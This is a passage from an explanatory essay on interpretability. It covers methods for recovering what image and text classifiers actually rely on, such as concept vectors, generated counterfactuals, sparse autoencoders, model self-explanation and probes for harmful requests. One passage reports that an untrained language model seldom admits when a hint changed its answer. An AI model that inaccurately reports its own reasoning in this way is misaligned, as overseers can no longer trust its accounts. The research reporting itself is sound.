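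- **Bone.** Bones tend to be denser in Black patients. When the researchers removed the information about bone density from the X-rays, the networks still scored 0.96 and 0.94.

The researchers also blurred the X-rays, cropped them, added noise and filtered out everything but fine detail. The networks could still predict race, and no single region or level of detail held the whole signal. A heat map is of little use in such a case, because it can only show that the evidence is spread out.

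None of these tests rules out a criterion that combines many weak clues. The disease labels achieve less than a quarter of the networks' improvement over guessing. But under the same bell-curve assumption as before, about 45 independent clues, each with an AUROC of just 0.61, would together reach 0.97. Someone who tested the clues one at a time would dismiss them all. If the criterion is a combination like this, there may be no short way to state it.

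### Cameras, distortion and fat

Part of the criterion may depend on how hospitals and their machines produce the images rather than on patients' bodies. William Lotter reported in *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) that the settings for taking and processing an X-ray affect a network's predictions of race.

Research on ultrasound films of the heart supports a similar conclusion. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks predicted age and sex well, even at another institution. Their predictions of race were weaker and transferred badly. The study concludes that the networks predicted race from other characteristics that vary with it in the population. This explanation doesn't apply as readily to chest X-rays, where predictions of race remained accurate from one hospital to the next.

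Wang and colleagues tried to remove the signal without first identifying it. Using 194,359 chest X-rays, they rotated each training picture by up to 90 degrees either way, slanted it, shrank it and applied a fisheye distortion, all by random amounts. Networks trained on the distorted pictures were worse at recognising race, age and sex but still good at finding disease. The gap in error rates between racial groups shrank by only about 5 per cent, and the gap between the sexes by about 22 per cent. Random distortion makes sizes, angles and proportions unreliable, so the networks had presumably been using some of these, but the experiment does not show which.

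A study of heart scans made more progress by cutting up the images. Lee, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2025), in *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, used magnetic resonance scans of 218 Black and 218 White people, matched for age and sex. A single centre made all the scans with the same model of scanner, so a network could not use differences between hospitals to identify race. The network still identified race correctly 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

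Grad-CAM put the hottest spot on the heart in only 6 per cent of the test images. In 42 per cent it was on other parts of the body, such as the fat under the skin, and in 50 per cent it was on artefacts, including faint copies of the skin and fat that the scanner adds to the image. Lee and colleagues then checked the maps by training new networks on altered images. Accuracy fell to 55.4 per cent when they cropped the scans tightly around the heart, but was 91.3 per cent when they kept the whole scan and blurred the heart, which preserved nine-tenths of the original advantage over guessing.

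This accounts for far more of a classifier's accuracy than the five features of the retina do, but it identifies only a location. Cropping removed the fat and most of the artefacts together, so it can't show which of them mattered, or whether the network responded to the fat's thickness, its brightness or something else. Thickness is a reasonable guess, because the Black participants had a slightly higher average body mass index, 28.6 against 26.9. The heart also provided some information. A network that received only expert-drawn outlines of the heart's chambers and muscle was right 74.2 per cent of the time, although those outlines also showed the heart's position in the frame, which cropping removes.

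Lee and colleagues cared about race because networks that trace the heart's outline had been less accurate for groups with few scans in the training data. Knowing where most of the signal lay, they trained the tracing networks on cropped scans, and the difference in accuracy between Black and White patients shrank but did not disappear.

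## Methods that recover a learned criterion

Cropping or blurring a scan can show which part of it a network relies on, but not what the network responds to there. To put the criterion into words, designers can test a property they already suspect, or generate pairs of pictures that the network sorts differently and look for the difference. They can also have a computer break the network's internal activity into simpler patterns and then name those. If the classifier is a language model, they can ask it to describe the criterion.

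### Testing a suspected concept

Suppose the designers of the mole network suspect that it relies on yellow light. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, devised a way to test such a suspicion without retraining the network. They define the concept with pictures instead of words:

1. Collect photographs that show the concept, such as moles under yellow light, and a batch of random photographs.
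2. Run both sets through the network and record the outputs of the neurons in one layer, which are called the layer's activations.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the yellow photographs, is the concept activation vector.
4. Take the photographs labelled cancerous. For each one, calculate how fast the cancer score would rise if the activations moved a little way in that direction.
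5. Report the share of these photographs for which the score would rise.

The fourth step uses a directional derivative. Let *f*(*x*) be the activations for photograph *x*, let *h* be the rest of the network, which turns activations into a cancer score, and let *v* be the concept activation vector, scaled to length 1. Then:

sensitivity = lim (ε → 0) [*h*(*f*(*x*) + ε*v*) − *h*(*f*(*x*))] / ε = ∇*h*(*f*(*x*)) · *v*

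The symbol ∇*h* stands for the list of the score's slopes, one for each neuron. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose the layer has two neurons and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). A photograph with slopes of 1.0 and 0.5 has a sensitivity of (1.0 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.8), or 1.0. Three others, with slopes of (0.5, −0.2), (0.2, 0.4) and (−0.5, 0.2), have sensitivities of 0.14, 0.44 and −0.14. Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the concept's score is 0.75. Only the signs count toward the concept's score, so a value near 1 doesn't show that yellow light has a large effect.

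Any batch of pictures will produce some direction, even if the pictures have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with new random photographs each time. They discard a concept unless its scores differ reliably from 0.5.

The researchers checked the method against a known answer by writing captions onto photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers. They trained four networks, each on a version of the collection with a different share of wrong captions. A network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both, and the researchers found out which by testing its accuracy with the captions removed. All four networks relied more on the picture for taxis, but some relied on the caption for cucumbers. The concept scores closely matched these results. When 50 people tried to work out from heat maps what the networks relied on, they were right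 52 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic retinopathy from 0 to 4. For the worst grade, the signs that doctors look for had high scores. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a worse grade also had a high score, and the network often misclassified grade 1 as grade 2.

Such a test produces a statement like "for 90 per cent of the cancerous moles, a shift towards yellow light would raise the score". The words "yellow light" are only as reliable as the example pictures used to make the vector. When Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, the closest matches were pinstripes, presumably because of the executives' suits. Similarly, if all the yellow photographs came from one hospital, the vector might partly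 represent that hospital's camera.

Concept vectors are most useful for properties that nobody can switch on and off as they can the lamps, such as a patient's skin colour. But someone has to think of the property first. If a designer tests ragged outlines, colour variation and body hair, and finds that all of them matter, the results won't show that she forgot to test the lamps.

### Pictures that change the verdict

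*Explaining in Style* (2021) describes StylEx, a system Google researchers built to find properties that nobody has proposed. An encoder turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and a generator turns the list back into a photograph. A third network, the discriminator, learns to tell generated photographs from real ones, while the generator learns to make them harder to tell apart. The generator has many adjustable settings, and a single setting often controls one visible trait, such as the size of a cat's pupils.

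An ordinary generator may leave out the very detail that a classifier uses. StylEx prevents this by including the classifier in the generator's training. The loss has four parts:

loss = *L*_adv + *L*_reg + *L*_rec + *L*_cls

The first part penalises unrealistic pictures and the second is a technical term that regularises the generator. The third measures how much the rebuilt photograph *x*′ differs from the original *x*. The fourth measures how much the classifier's output *C* differs between them, added up over the classes:

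*L*_cls = Σ *C*(*x*′) ln [*C*(*x*′) / *C*(*x*)]

Suppose the mole network gives an original photograph a 0.9 probability of cancer and the rebuilt one 0.6. Then *L*_cls is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.1), or about 0.31. If the two outputs were the same, *L*_cls would be zero. To reduce this part of the loss, the generator has to reproduce whatever the network responds to, even if no person has noticed it.

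After training, a search program raises and lowers each setting in many photographs and averages the effect on the classifier's score. It picks the setting with the largest average effect, sets aside the photographs where that effect was large enough, and repeats the search on the rest. People then compare pictures from before and after each change and describe the difference.

The researchers tested this on 1,000 pictures for each of several classifiers. They counted how often changing ten or fewer settings reversed the classifier's decision, then repeated the count with a generator trained without the classifier.

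| What the classifier sorts | Decisions reversed by StylEx | Decisions reversed when training ignored the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Retinas with or without diabetic swelling | 100% | 0% |
| Faces by apparent age | 93.9% | 93.0% |
| Sick and healthy leaves | 91.2% | 58.2% |
| Faces by apparent gender | 83.2% | 82.7% |
| Species of wild cat | 66.7% | 18.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 25.0% | 15.7% |

When the generator was trained without the classifier, it produced only retinas that were classified as healthy, so there was no disease to add or remove. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that it took 40 settings to reverse 94 per cent of the classifier's decisions, and a full description of that classifier's criterion would be a long list.

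After seeing examples of one of the changes, people picked out another example of it from two options 92 to 98 per cent of the time, depending on the classifier. When others described the most important change for the apparent-age classifier in a few words, all of them wrote "glasses". But the researchers asked for descriptions only of faces and pets, because ordinary people know what to look for in those images. The changes to retinas matched known signs of disease, so the researchers didn't test whether anyone could describe an unfamiliar change.

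StylEx yields statements such as "adding glasses makes this classifier more likely to call the face old". *Explaining in Style* stresses that such statements are about the classifier, not about ageing. They also don't rule out other influences on the classifier, because the generator can only vary what it has learned to draw.

Newer systems use diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise step by step. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* reports that one such system could turn a healthy retina into a diseased one by adding lesions while leaving the patient's vessels and optic disc recognisable. Experts found the results realistic, which makes them easier to interpret, but a realistic lesion isn't necessarily what the classifier responded to in real patients.

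In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), Alex DeGrave and colleagues used generated pictures to audit skin-cancer classifiers. They altered photographs until a classifier's output changed, and dermatologists then described the differences they saw. The classifiers relied partly on pigment patterns in the mole or lesion, which dermatologists also use, but also on the texture of the surrounding skin and the picture's colour balance. The reliance on colour balance closely resembles the yellow lamps in the running example, and the researchers could find it without suspecting it beforehand. They still needed dermatologists to judge which differences were medically sensible.

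### Breaking activity into features

Researchers can also look for a learned criterion in a network's activations, but single neurons are hard to label because the network's representations are distributed across many of them. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) describes a sparse autoencoder as a small extra network meant to separate the overlapping concepts. It rewrites a list of activations as a list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from the few that are not zero.

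Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, use a version with these equations, where *e* is the original list of numbers, *z* the list of features and *ê* the rebuilt list:

*z* = ReLU(TopK(*W*_enc(*e* − *b*_pre) + *b*_enc))

*ê* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

loss = ‖*e* − *ê*‖²

The first line is the encoder. *W*_enc is a table of weights and the *b* terms are adjustable constants. TopK keeps the *k* largest results and sets the others to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative numbers to zero. The second line, the decoder, adds up one direction for each active feature. The loss is the squared distance between the original and the copy. Many other sparse autoencoders omit TopK and instead add a penalty to the loss for using features.

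Suppose a layer has two neurons, but the autoencoder has three features, with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). All the constants are zero, *k* is 1, and the encoder and decoder use the same directions. For a text with activations of (1.2, 1.6), the encoder calculates 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. It keeps only the 2.0, and the decoder rebuilds 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8), which is (1.2, 1.6). With only the first two features, the encoder would have kept 1.6 and the decoder would have rebuilt (0, 1.6), for a loss of 1.44. The third feature's value is therefore enough to rebuild this text's activations, although no single neuron corresponds to that feature.

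A feature is only a number, so it still needs a description. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains how researchers usually automate this. They show a language model texts that activate the feature to different degrees and ask for a short description. To check that the description is accurate and doesn't just sound sensible, they give the model only the description and measure how well it predicts where the feature will be active in new texts.

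### From features to sentences that predict a label

Movva and colleagues' method, HypotheSAEs, produces sentences about what predicts a label. One of their collections consists of pairs of headlines for the same article, along with which headline more readers clicked. The researchers first train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings, lists of 1,536 numbers that an existing model calculates for each text. They then choose the features that best predict the clicks by minimising this quantity:

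(1/*N*) ‖*y* − *Zw*‖² + λ (|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …)

Here *N* is the number of texts, *y* lists the outcomes, *Z* lists every feature's value for every text, and *w* holds one weight per feature. The last term charges for every weight, so most weights end up at exactly zero. Raising λ removes more features, and the researchers adjust it until they have the number they want. (For outcomes with only two values, they replace the squared error with a loss suited to classification.)

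For each remaining feature, the researchers give a language model ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and the model describes the difference. They collect several descriptions, have another model mark which of 200 further texts fit each one, and keep the description that best separates strong from weak activations. "Mentions being surprised or shocked" predicted more clicks, while asking the reader a question predicted fewer.

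Putting a feature into words can lose some of its predictive power, and Movva and colleagues prove a limit on the loss. Let *S* be the difference in average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that lack it, ignoring its sign, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Treat the description as a classifier that flags texts activating the feature, with precision and recall defined as they were for moles. Then:

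|*S*(description) − *S*(feature)| ≤ (1 − the smaller of precision and recall) / *m*

where *m* is the share of texts without the feature or the share that don't fit the description, whichever is smaller. Suppose a feature is active in 5 per cent of texts, and those texts get clicks 30 percentage points more often than others. A description with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.85 can lose at most 0.15 / 0.95, or about 16 points. Texts that fit the description must therefore get clicks at least 14 points more often. The designers don't need a perfect description to have a useful one, and they can calculate how imperfect it is.

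The method produced 60 sentences for headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in Congress, and 45 of them were statistically significant predictors in texts the researchers had set aside. The best competing method produced 24 significant predictors.

These sentences are about the label. To study a particular classifier instead, designers could replace the labels with its outputs and run the same procedure. Even then, a property could predict the outputs without influencing them. If bad restaurant reviews often mention both food poisoning and refunds, each will predict a low score from a classifier that responds to only one. Deleting the sentence about refunds and running the classifier again would help show whether mentioning refunds affects the score.

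Background differences can also mislead. In doctors' notes from two hospitals, a phrase might predict cancer only because doctors at one hospital use it more often and treat more cancer patients. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the selection step so that researchers can account for a variable such as the hospital. If the phrase predicted nothing within either hospital, they would have reason to drop it. But someone has to name the hospital as a relevant variable, which is some of the same difficulty that concept vectors have.

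A network also has no single definitive list of features. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that sparse autoencoders trained from different random starting values often find different features. A feature that one of them finds is therefore worth investigating, but the absence of a "yellow light" feature from one list wouldn't show that the mole network doesn't use yellow light. In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues similarly recommend sparse autoencoders for discovering concepts nobody had thought of, while accepting that they may be worse than other methods for acting on concepts people already know.

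### Specialists name a computer's groups

Language models can describe texts because the concepts are mostly familiar. With medical images, experts may not have words for the groups a network separates. Holland, Kaye and colleagues (2024) asked eye specialists about this in *Deep Learning–Based Clustering of OCT Images for Biomarker Discovery*. They used cross-sectional scans of the retina to study age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

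Researchers trained a network on 46,496 scans from 3,456 patients without giving it any diagnoses. A program made two versions of each scan by changing the brightness, contrast, angle, proportions and cropping. The network learned to give both versions similar internal representations, and so to ignore those changes. A standard procedure then sorted the scans into 30 groups by the similarity of their representations.

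Two teams, each with one senior and one junior ophthalmologist, separately spent an hour and a half on the groups, about three minutes on each. For each group, they looked at ten random scans with heat maps and named up to three common features. They then saw ten more scans, and a feature counted only if most of those had it too.

The teams gave matching descriptions for 27 of the 30 groups. Twenty-three concerned the disease, and four concerned the quality of the image or scan. Seven of the 23 matched signs that doctors already use for grading. The other 16 showed subtypes or combinations that existing grading systems leave out, some of them recently proposed and some unknown.

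This suggests that experts can often describe a network's distinctions in terms they already have, even when nobody had drawn those distinctions before. Thick and thin choroids (the layer of blood vessels behind the retina) are an example. But the experts are describing what the scans in a group share, and the network may have grouped them by something else that correlates with it.

Holland and colleagues also limited what they could find when they chose their alterations. For instance, they taught the network to ignore overall brightness, and no group turned out to be based on it. This is sensible when looking for signs of disease, but if someone auditing the mole network taught a new network to ignore the colour of the light, she would hide the shortcut she needed to find.

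### Asking a language model

The mole network outputs only a score, but a language model that sorts texts can also answer questions about how it sorts them. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) tested this with rules that are easy to put into words, such as "contains the word 'lizard'", so that a lack of words could not explain a failure. The models were given strings of five words or numbers, marked true or false, and had to classify another string or state the rule.

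The researchers trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, until it classified more than 90 per cent of strings correctly under each of ten rules. The strings included some designed to mislead it, for instance by changing "paris" to "parisian". Asked to state the rule in its own words, it gave no correct answer in 200 attempts. After further training on correct answers, it still never stated seven of the ten rules correctly. GPT-4, which got its examples in the prompt, stated the rule correctly 72 per cent of the time for the three rules it applied best.

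Both models are long out of date, but the experiment separates the ability to apply a rule from the ability to state it, which are easy to confuse. Like the chick sexers, GPT-3 sorted well but could not explain how. GPT-4's correct answers are harder to interpret, because it could have inferred the rule from the examples it was given, as a person would, without any access to its own processing.

Later researchers have trained models specifically for this task. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) begin with facts they can establish from outside the model. In one experiment, they gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "Hint: A" at the end, and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict whether the answer would change.

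The trained copy's prediction was completely right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family given the same kind of training, and 9 per cent for the untrained Qwen model. The hint had changed the answer in roughly half of the questions, but the untrained model reported a change only 8.6 per cent of the time. Asking a model whether a hint influenced it can therefore be quite informative if researchers have trained it on the right answers, but is unreliable with an ordinary model.

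Li and colleagues think the trained models benefit from privileged access to their own workings, but their other results suggest that having internal activity similar to the target's may be enough. When models learned to describe the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, that model scored 76 out of 100, its predecessor Llama-3-8B scored 77, and Qwen scored 70. A close relative may therefore do as well as the model itself. Which explanation is right makes little difference to designers who only want an accurate description.

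The training depends on other methods for its correct answers. Someone first has to remove the hints or label the features, and the model learns to predict what those procedures would have shown. This can save a lot of work. With less than one per cent of the labelled features, Llama reached between 71 and 89 per cent of its final performance, depending on the measure. But Li and colleagues say that when the stakes are high, people must still check a model's descriptions by more rigorous means.

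### What a model can put into words

A language model's answers may also have a more basic limit. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the part of a model's internal activity that can lead it to name a concept. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, starts from the activations *h* at some intermediate layer. It estimates how a small change there would affect the final layer, averaged over a thousand prompts and over all later positions in the text:

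*J* = average of (∂*h*_final / ∂*h*)

Multiplying *h* by *J* gives a rough forecast of what these activations would contribute to the final layer. The model already has a table of weights, *W*_U, for converting final activations into a score for every word or word fragment it can output. Applying it to the forecast, after a standard rescaling, gives a ranked list of words:

lens(*h*) = softmax(*W*_U · norm(*Jh*))

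Softmax only turns the scores into probabilities. Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it counted to five. The words "halfway" and "done" appeared in the lens's output, although neither was in the prompt or the answer.

At any moment, only a few such word directions are strongly active, and most of the model's features lie outside the space they form. When the researchers suppressed this space, the model could still write fluently and make sense of its input, but it had trouble with more complex reasoning. If a model classified messages mainly by features outside the space, it might sort them well but be unable to report accurately how it did so, like the shoppers who never mentioned where the stockings lay.

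Designers might still be able to state a criterion that the model can't report. A sparse autoencoder might isolate the relevant feature, and a person could then describe it. The lens also misses some concepts because, in its basic form, it finds only those that a single word or word fragment can express. Gurnee and colleagues describe it as an approximate and incomplete tool.

### Concepts that have no word yet

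All these methods work best when the right words already exist. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that such words are often missing because people and machines divide up the world differently. They propose coining words for human concepts that people want to teach machines and for machine concepts that people need to learn. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but precise enough to be informative.

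Two coined words for language models demonstrate the idea. One lets users control the length of an answer, and the other produces more varied answers. Both give a machine a word for a concept people already have. Designers who want to understand the mole network need a word that teaches people a concept the network already uses. They could call an unfamiliar skin texture "glavish", but the word would be useless until dermatologists learned to recognise glavish moles.

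People can learn a program's concepts from examples. The program AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used its internal representations to extract concepts that seemed to go beyond what chess players know. They taught these concepts to four top grandmasters using prototypes, positions that illustrate a concept especially well. All four got better at solving such positions.

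Four players are too few to show how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. Still, it's encouraging that people at the top of their field could learn anything from a network this way. Unlike the novice chick sexers, they had no instruction sheet stating the difference, and they learned mostly from the positions.

People can learn to apply a concept without being able to judge it. A grandmaster can judge a new idea by whether it wins games, and dermatologists could compare glavish moles with biopsies. But suppose a bank trained its staff on thousands of past decisions until they refused the same applicants as its network did. The staff could then apply the network's criterion, but they still couldn't tell an applicant whether it was fair.

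## What a recovered criterion adds to control

Bank staff trained to copy a network's refusals could predict its decisions without being able to judge or change them. Predicting a classifier's outputs, correcting it and judging the grounds for its decisions are separate tasks, and a statement of its criterion may help with one but not another.

### A test for each use

One can test prediction by giving someone the statement and a batch of new inputs, then counting how often they correctly predict the classifier's output. In the yellow-lamp example, someone who thinks the network detects cancer, and who has the biopsy results, will predict 988 of its 1,000 outputs correctly, while someone who knows about the lamps will predict all 1,000. Their predictions differ on only 12 photographs, so a fair test needs many more photographs of cancerous moles under white light and benign moles under yellow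 light.

To test whether the statement helps them correct the network, designers use it to choose a change, make that change, and measure accuracy on inputs where the unwanted property no longer correlates with the label. They should also try the best change they can think of without the statement. If new photographs alone would have worked as well, the statement added nothing to their ability to correct the network.

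Researchers can test reviewers' judgment by planting a bad criterion in some networks but not in others, then checking whether reviewers who read a statement of each network's criterion reject the networks with the bad one. This tests only whether reviewers notice a bad criterion. A dermatologist or a bank's managers still have to decide what makes a criterion bad.

### Faithful and merely plausible descriptions

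A description is plausible if it makes sense to the people who read it. It is faithful if the network really works that way. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, measure this by switching off everything that a description leaves out. They replace each omitted part's activity with its average, so that it no longer carries information about the particular input, and calculate:

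faithfulness = [*m*(described parts) − *m*(nothing)] / [*m*(whole network) − *m*(nothing)]

Here *m* is some measure of performance, and "nothing" means that every part is fixed at its average. Suppose the mole network's scores for cancerous and benign moles differ by 0.6 on average, and by 0 when every part is fixed. If they differ by 0.48 when only the described parts work normally, the faithfulness is 0.8.

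A description of how a model decides can be easy to follow yet explain little of the model's performance. Marks and colleagues studied how a small language model chooses between "do" and "does" after "The athlete that the managers like". They found a circuit of 86 parts that people could read as a sensible procedure. Some parts detect whether the subject is singular, others detect the clause between the subject and the verb, and others promote the matching verb. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.21, so about four-fifths of the model's performance depended on something else.

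A high faithfulness score isn't enough either, because the description may be incomplete. Suppose the mole network can recognise the first hospital's photographs by either their yellow light or the grain of its camera alone. A description that mentions only the light could have a faithfulness of 1, but the network would still sort by hospital after a designer standardised the lamps. Marks and colleagues therefore also switch off the described parts and measure how well the remaining parts perform. If the description is complete, they should perform no better than a network with every part switched off.

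### Professors and nurses

The same work contains the best evidence that a recovered criterion can help people correct a classifier. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations of Pythia-70M, a very small language model, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women. A classifier that had learned gender instead of profession would fit these data perfectly, and no test on biographies with the same gender split could reveal the mistake.

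The researchers used sparse autoencoders to break the model's activity into features. They then estimated how much each feature mattered to the classifier:

effect = *m*(feature set to zero) − *m*(feature as it is)

In this formula, *m* is the loss, which is higher when the classifier gives the right profession a lower probability. Running the model again for every feature would take too long, so they estimated each feature's effect from the slope of the loss. If a feature has a value of 2 and the loss falls by 0.3 for each unit of it, setting the feature to zero should raise the loss by about 0.6. Because the slope can change between zero and the feature's actual value, they averaged it over ten points in that range.

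This left 67 features for people to inspect. For each one, the researchers read passages that strongly activated it, drawn from a general collection of text, and looked at which words it made the model more likely to produce. They judged 55 irrelevant to a person's profession, including some that promoted language associated with women, and set all 55 to zero. Nobody had to write a rule for recognising a professor, though Robbins's catch-22 implies that people who can judge the grounds could have written such a rule.

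The researchers tested the resulting classifier on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, a classifier that ignores gender should make predictions that match gender about 50 per cent of the time.

| Classifier | Output matches profession | Output matches gender | Accuracy for the worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
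| 55 features removed by human judgment | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then trained further on the original data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons removed with the help of gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

These figures also reveal how the original classifier would have looked to designers who had only biographies like the ones it learned from. Let *p* be its accuracy for male professors and female nurses, and *q* its accuracy for female professors and male nurses. Each pair makes up half the test, and for the second pair the output matches gender exactly when it gets the profession wrong. So:

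(*p* + *q*) / 2 = 0.619

(*p* + 1 − *q*) / 2 = 0.874

The solution is *p* = 0.993 and *q* = 0.245, so the classifier was right on more than 99 per cent of familiar biographies. Removing the features lowered *p* to 0.925 and raised *q* to 0.845. Designers with no female professors or male nurses to test would have seen only the drop in *p* and might well have reversed the change. To keep it, they would have needed confidence in their judgment that the classifier should not rely on gender.

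That judgment was also quite precise. For comparison, the researchers removed the 55 features that contributed most to matching gender in the balanced test. Overall accuracy was the same, at 88.5 per cent, but accuracy for the worst-served group was only 62.9 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent when people chose which features to remove.

Still, the researchers had planted the gender signal, so they knew what a suspicious feature might look like. Someone who inspected the 67 features without that knowledge might have missed some of the suspicious ones, and a larger model would have many more features to inspect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, includes this experiment among several promising results that each examine a single example and whose comparisons vary in rigour.

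### Reviewers who don't know what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the test of judgment on earlier methods in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. In one task, networks estimated a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray. The researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag only if adding it to other X-rays changed the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85 per cent of the time. Other networks learned from pictures with added stripes or a blurred background.

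When an X-ray contained the tag, heat maps from these networks usually marked it. Heat maps from sound networks often marked it too, even though those networks ignored the tag, so a reviewer who trusted the maps could have rejected a sound network. A reviewer who had only X-rays without the tag would have seen little sign of a problem in the maps. No kind of heat map reliably revealed the blur.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds. The scale ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". Some participants had a warning about possible shortcuts and others did not. These were the median answers for networks that relied on a shortcut:

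| Explanation provided | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| Concept vectors | 3 | 2 |

The explanations made people more hesitant, but none of the groups without a warning clearly rejected the faulty networks. Among people who had a warning, only those with concept vectors clearly rejected them. This is consistent with the fact that concept vectors can test only the concepts people propose.

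*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods and argues that some may detect unknown shortcuts after all. Methods that generate altered images, like the one used to audit skin-cancer classifiers, are better suited to detecting them than heat maps. Adebayo and colleagues' results therefore shouldn't be generalized to every method, but they do justify testing reviewers before relying on them.

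### Acting on a concept that has a name

Suppose designers do know the concept they want to change. With language models, researchers have studied a close relative of correction called steering, in which they push a model towards writing about a chosen concept. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared ways of doing this for 500 concepts in each of their tests. Another language model gave every answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept, for following the user's instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean:

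score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

An answer with 1, 2 and 2 points scores 1.5. An answer with no points in any one category scores 0. The researchers also tested how well most of the methods could detect whether a text contained the concept.

| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
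| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen by its existing description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The linear probe, which has one weight for each activation, was among the best methods for detecting a concept but among the worst for steering. Choosing the autoencoder feature with labelled examples greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. So people can find a direction in a network that reliably detects a concept, push activations along it, and get very little of the effect they wanted.

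Wu and colleagues attribute part of the autoencoders' poor performance to the descriptions of their features, which often named particular words and missed more abstract ideas. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested whether better descriptions would help. They matched features to the tags that people put on their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active in most posts with that tag and few others, and they kept only features that also seemed likely to influence the model's output. Steering with these features came close to LoRA, a common way of retraining a small part of a model, but didn't match simply asking the model in a prompt.

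Asking works well because developers train language models to follow instructions. The mole network takes no instructions, so we can learn little from the comparison about how to correct it. Detecting harmful requests is a closer parallel because it is a classification task. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on this task. They expected a probe limited to a few readable features to classify unfamiliar requests more accurately than one without that limit.

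They found the opposite. The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on requests disguised in ways absent from the training data. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new requests. The team lowered the priority of research on sparse autoencoders but kept them as a tool.

The autoencoders had nevertheless been useful before the comparison began. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless requests seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then found that only the harmless requests in their data included questions, while the harmful ones were all instructions. They removed this and other formatting differences before training the probes, which would presumably have learned them too. The best classifier therefore worked well partly because of a feature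 that people could read, though its own weights were no easier to read than before.

Peng and colleagues explain why a feature can be good enough to suggest a hypothesis but too unreliable for detection or steering. Every error in a feature used to detect or steer becomes an error in the result, whereas a designer can check a hypothesis directly. For example, once someone has thought of question marks, a program can count them without using the autoencoder again.

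The autoencoder may not have been essential even for finding the lead. Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults in data with simpler methods, such as reading the texts to which a linear probe responds most strongly. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, they recall that promising results for autoencoders kept disappearing once they compared them with a strong enough alternative. For control, whether designers find the lead matters more than which tool they use.

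Peng and colleagues also consider the objection that acting on known concepts is the more important problem. Whether it is more important depends on the case. With the mole network, discovering the lamps is the hard part, because changing a lamp is easy. With the biographies, everyone would suspect gender from the start, and the hard part is removing it from the classifier.

### Correcting without stating, stating without correcting

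The last row of the table about professors and nurses shows a correction that researchers made without stating the learned criterion. They trained a classifier on balanced data, and it worked better for the worst-off group than any of the edited classifiers. They had to know that gender might matter, but they didn't have to find out whether the old classifier had been using names, pronouns or descriptions of children.

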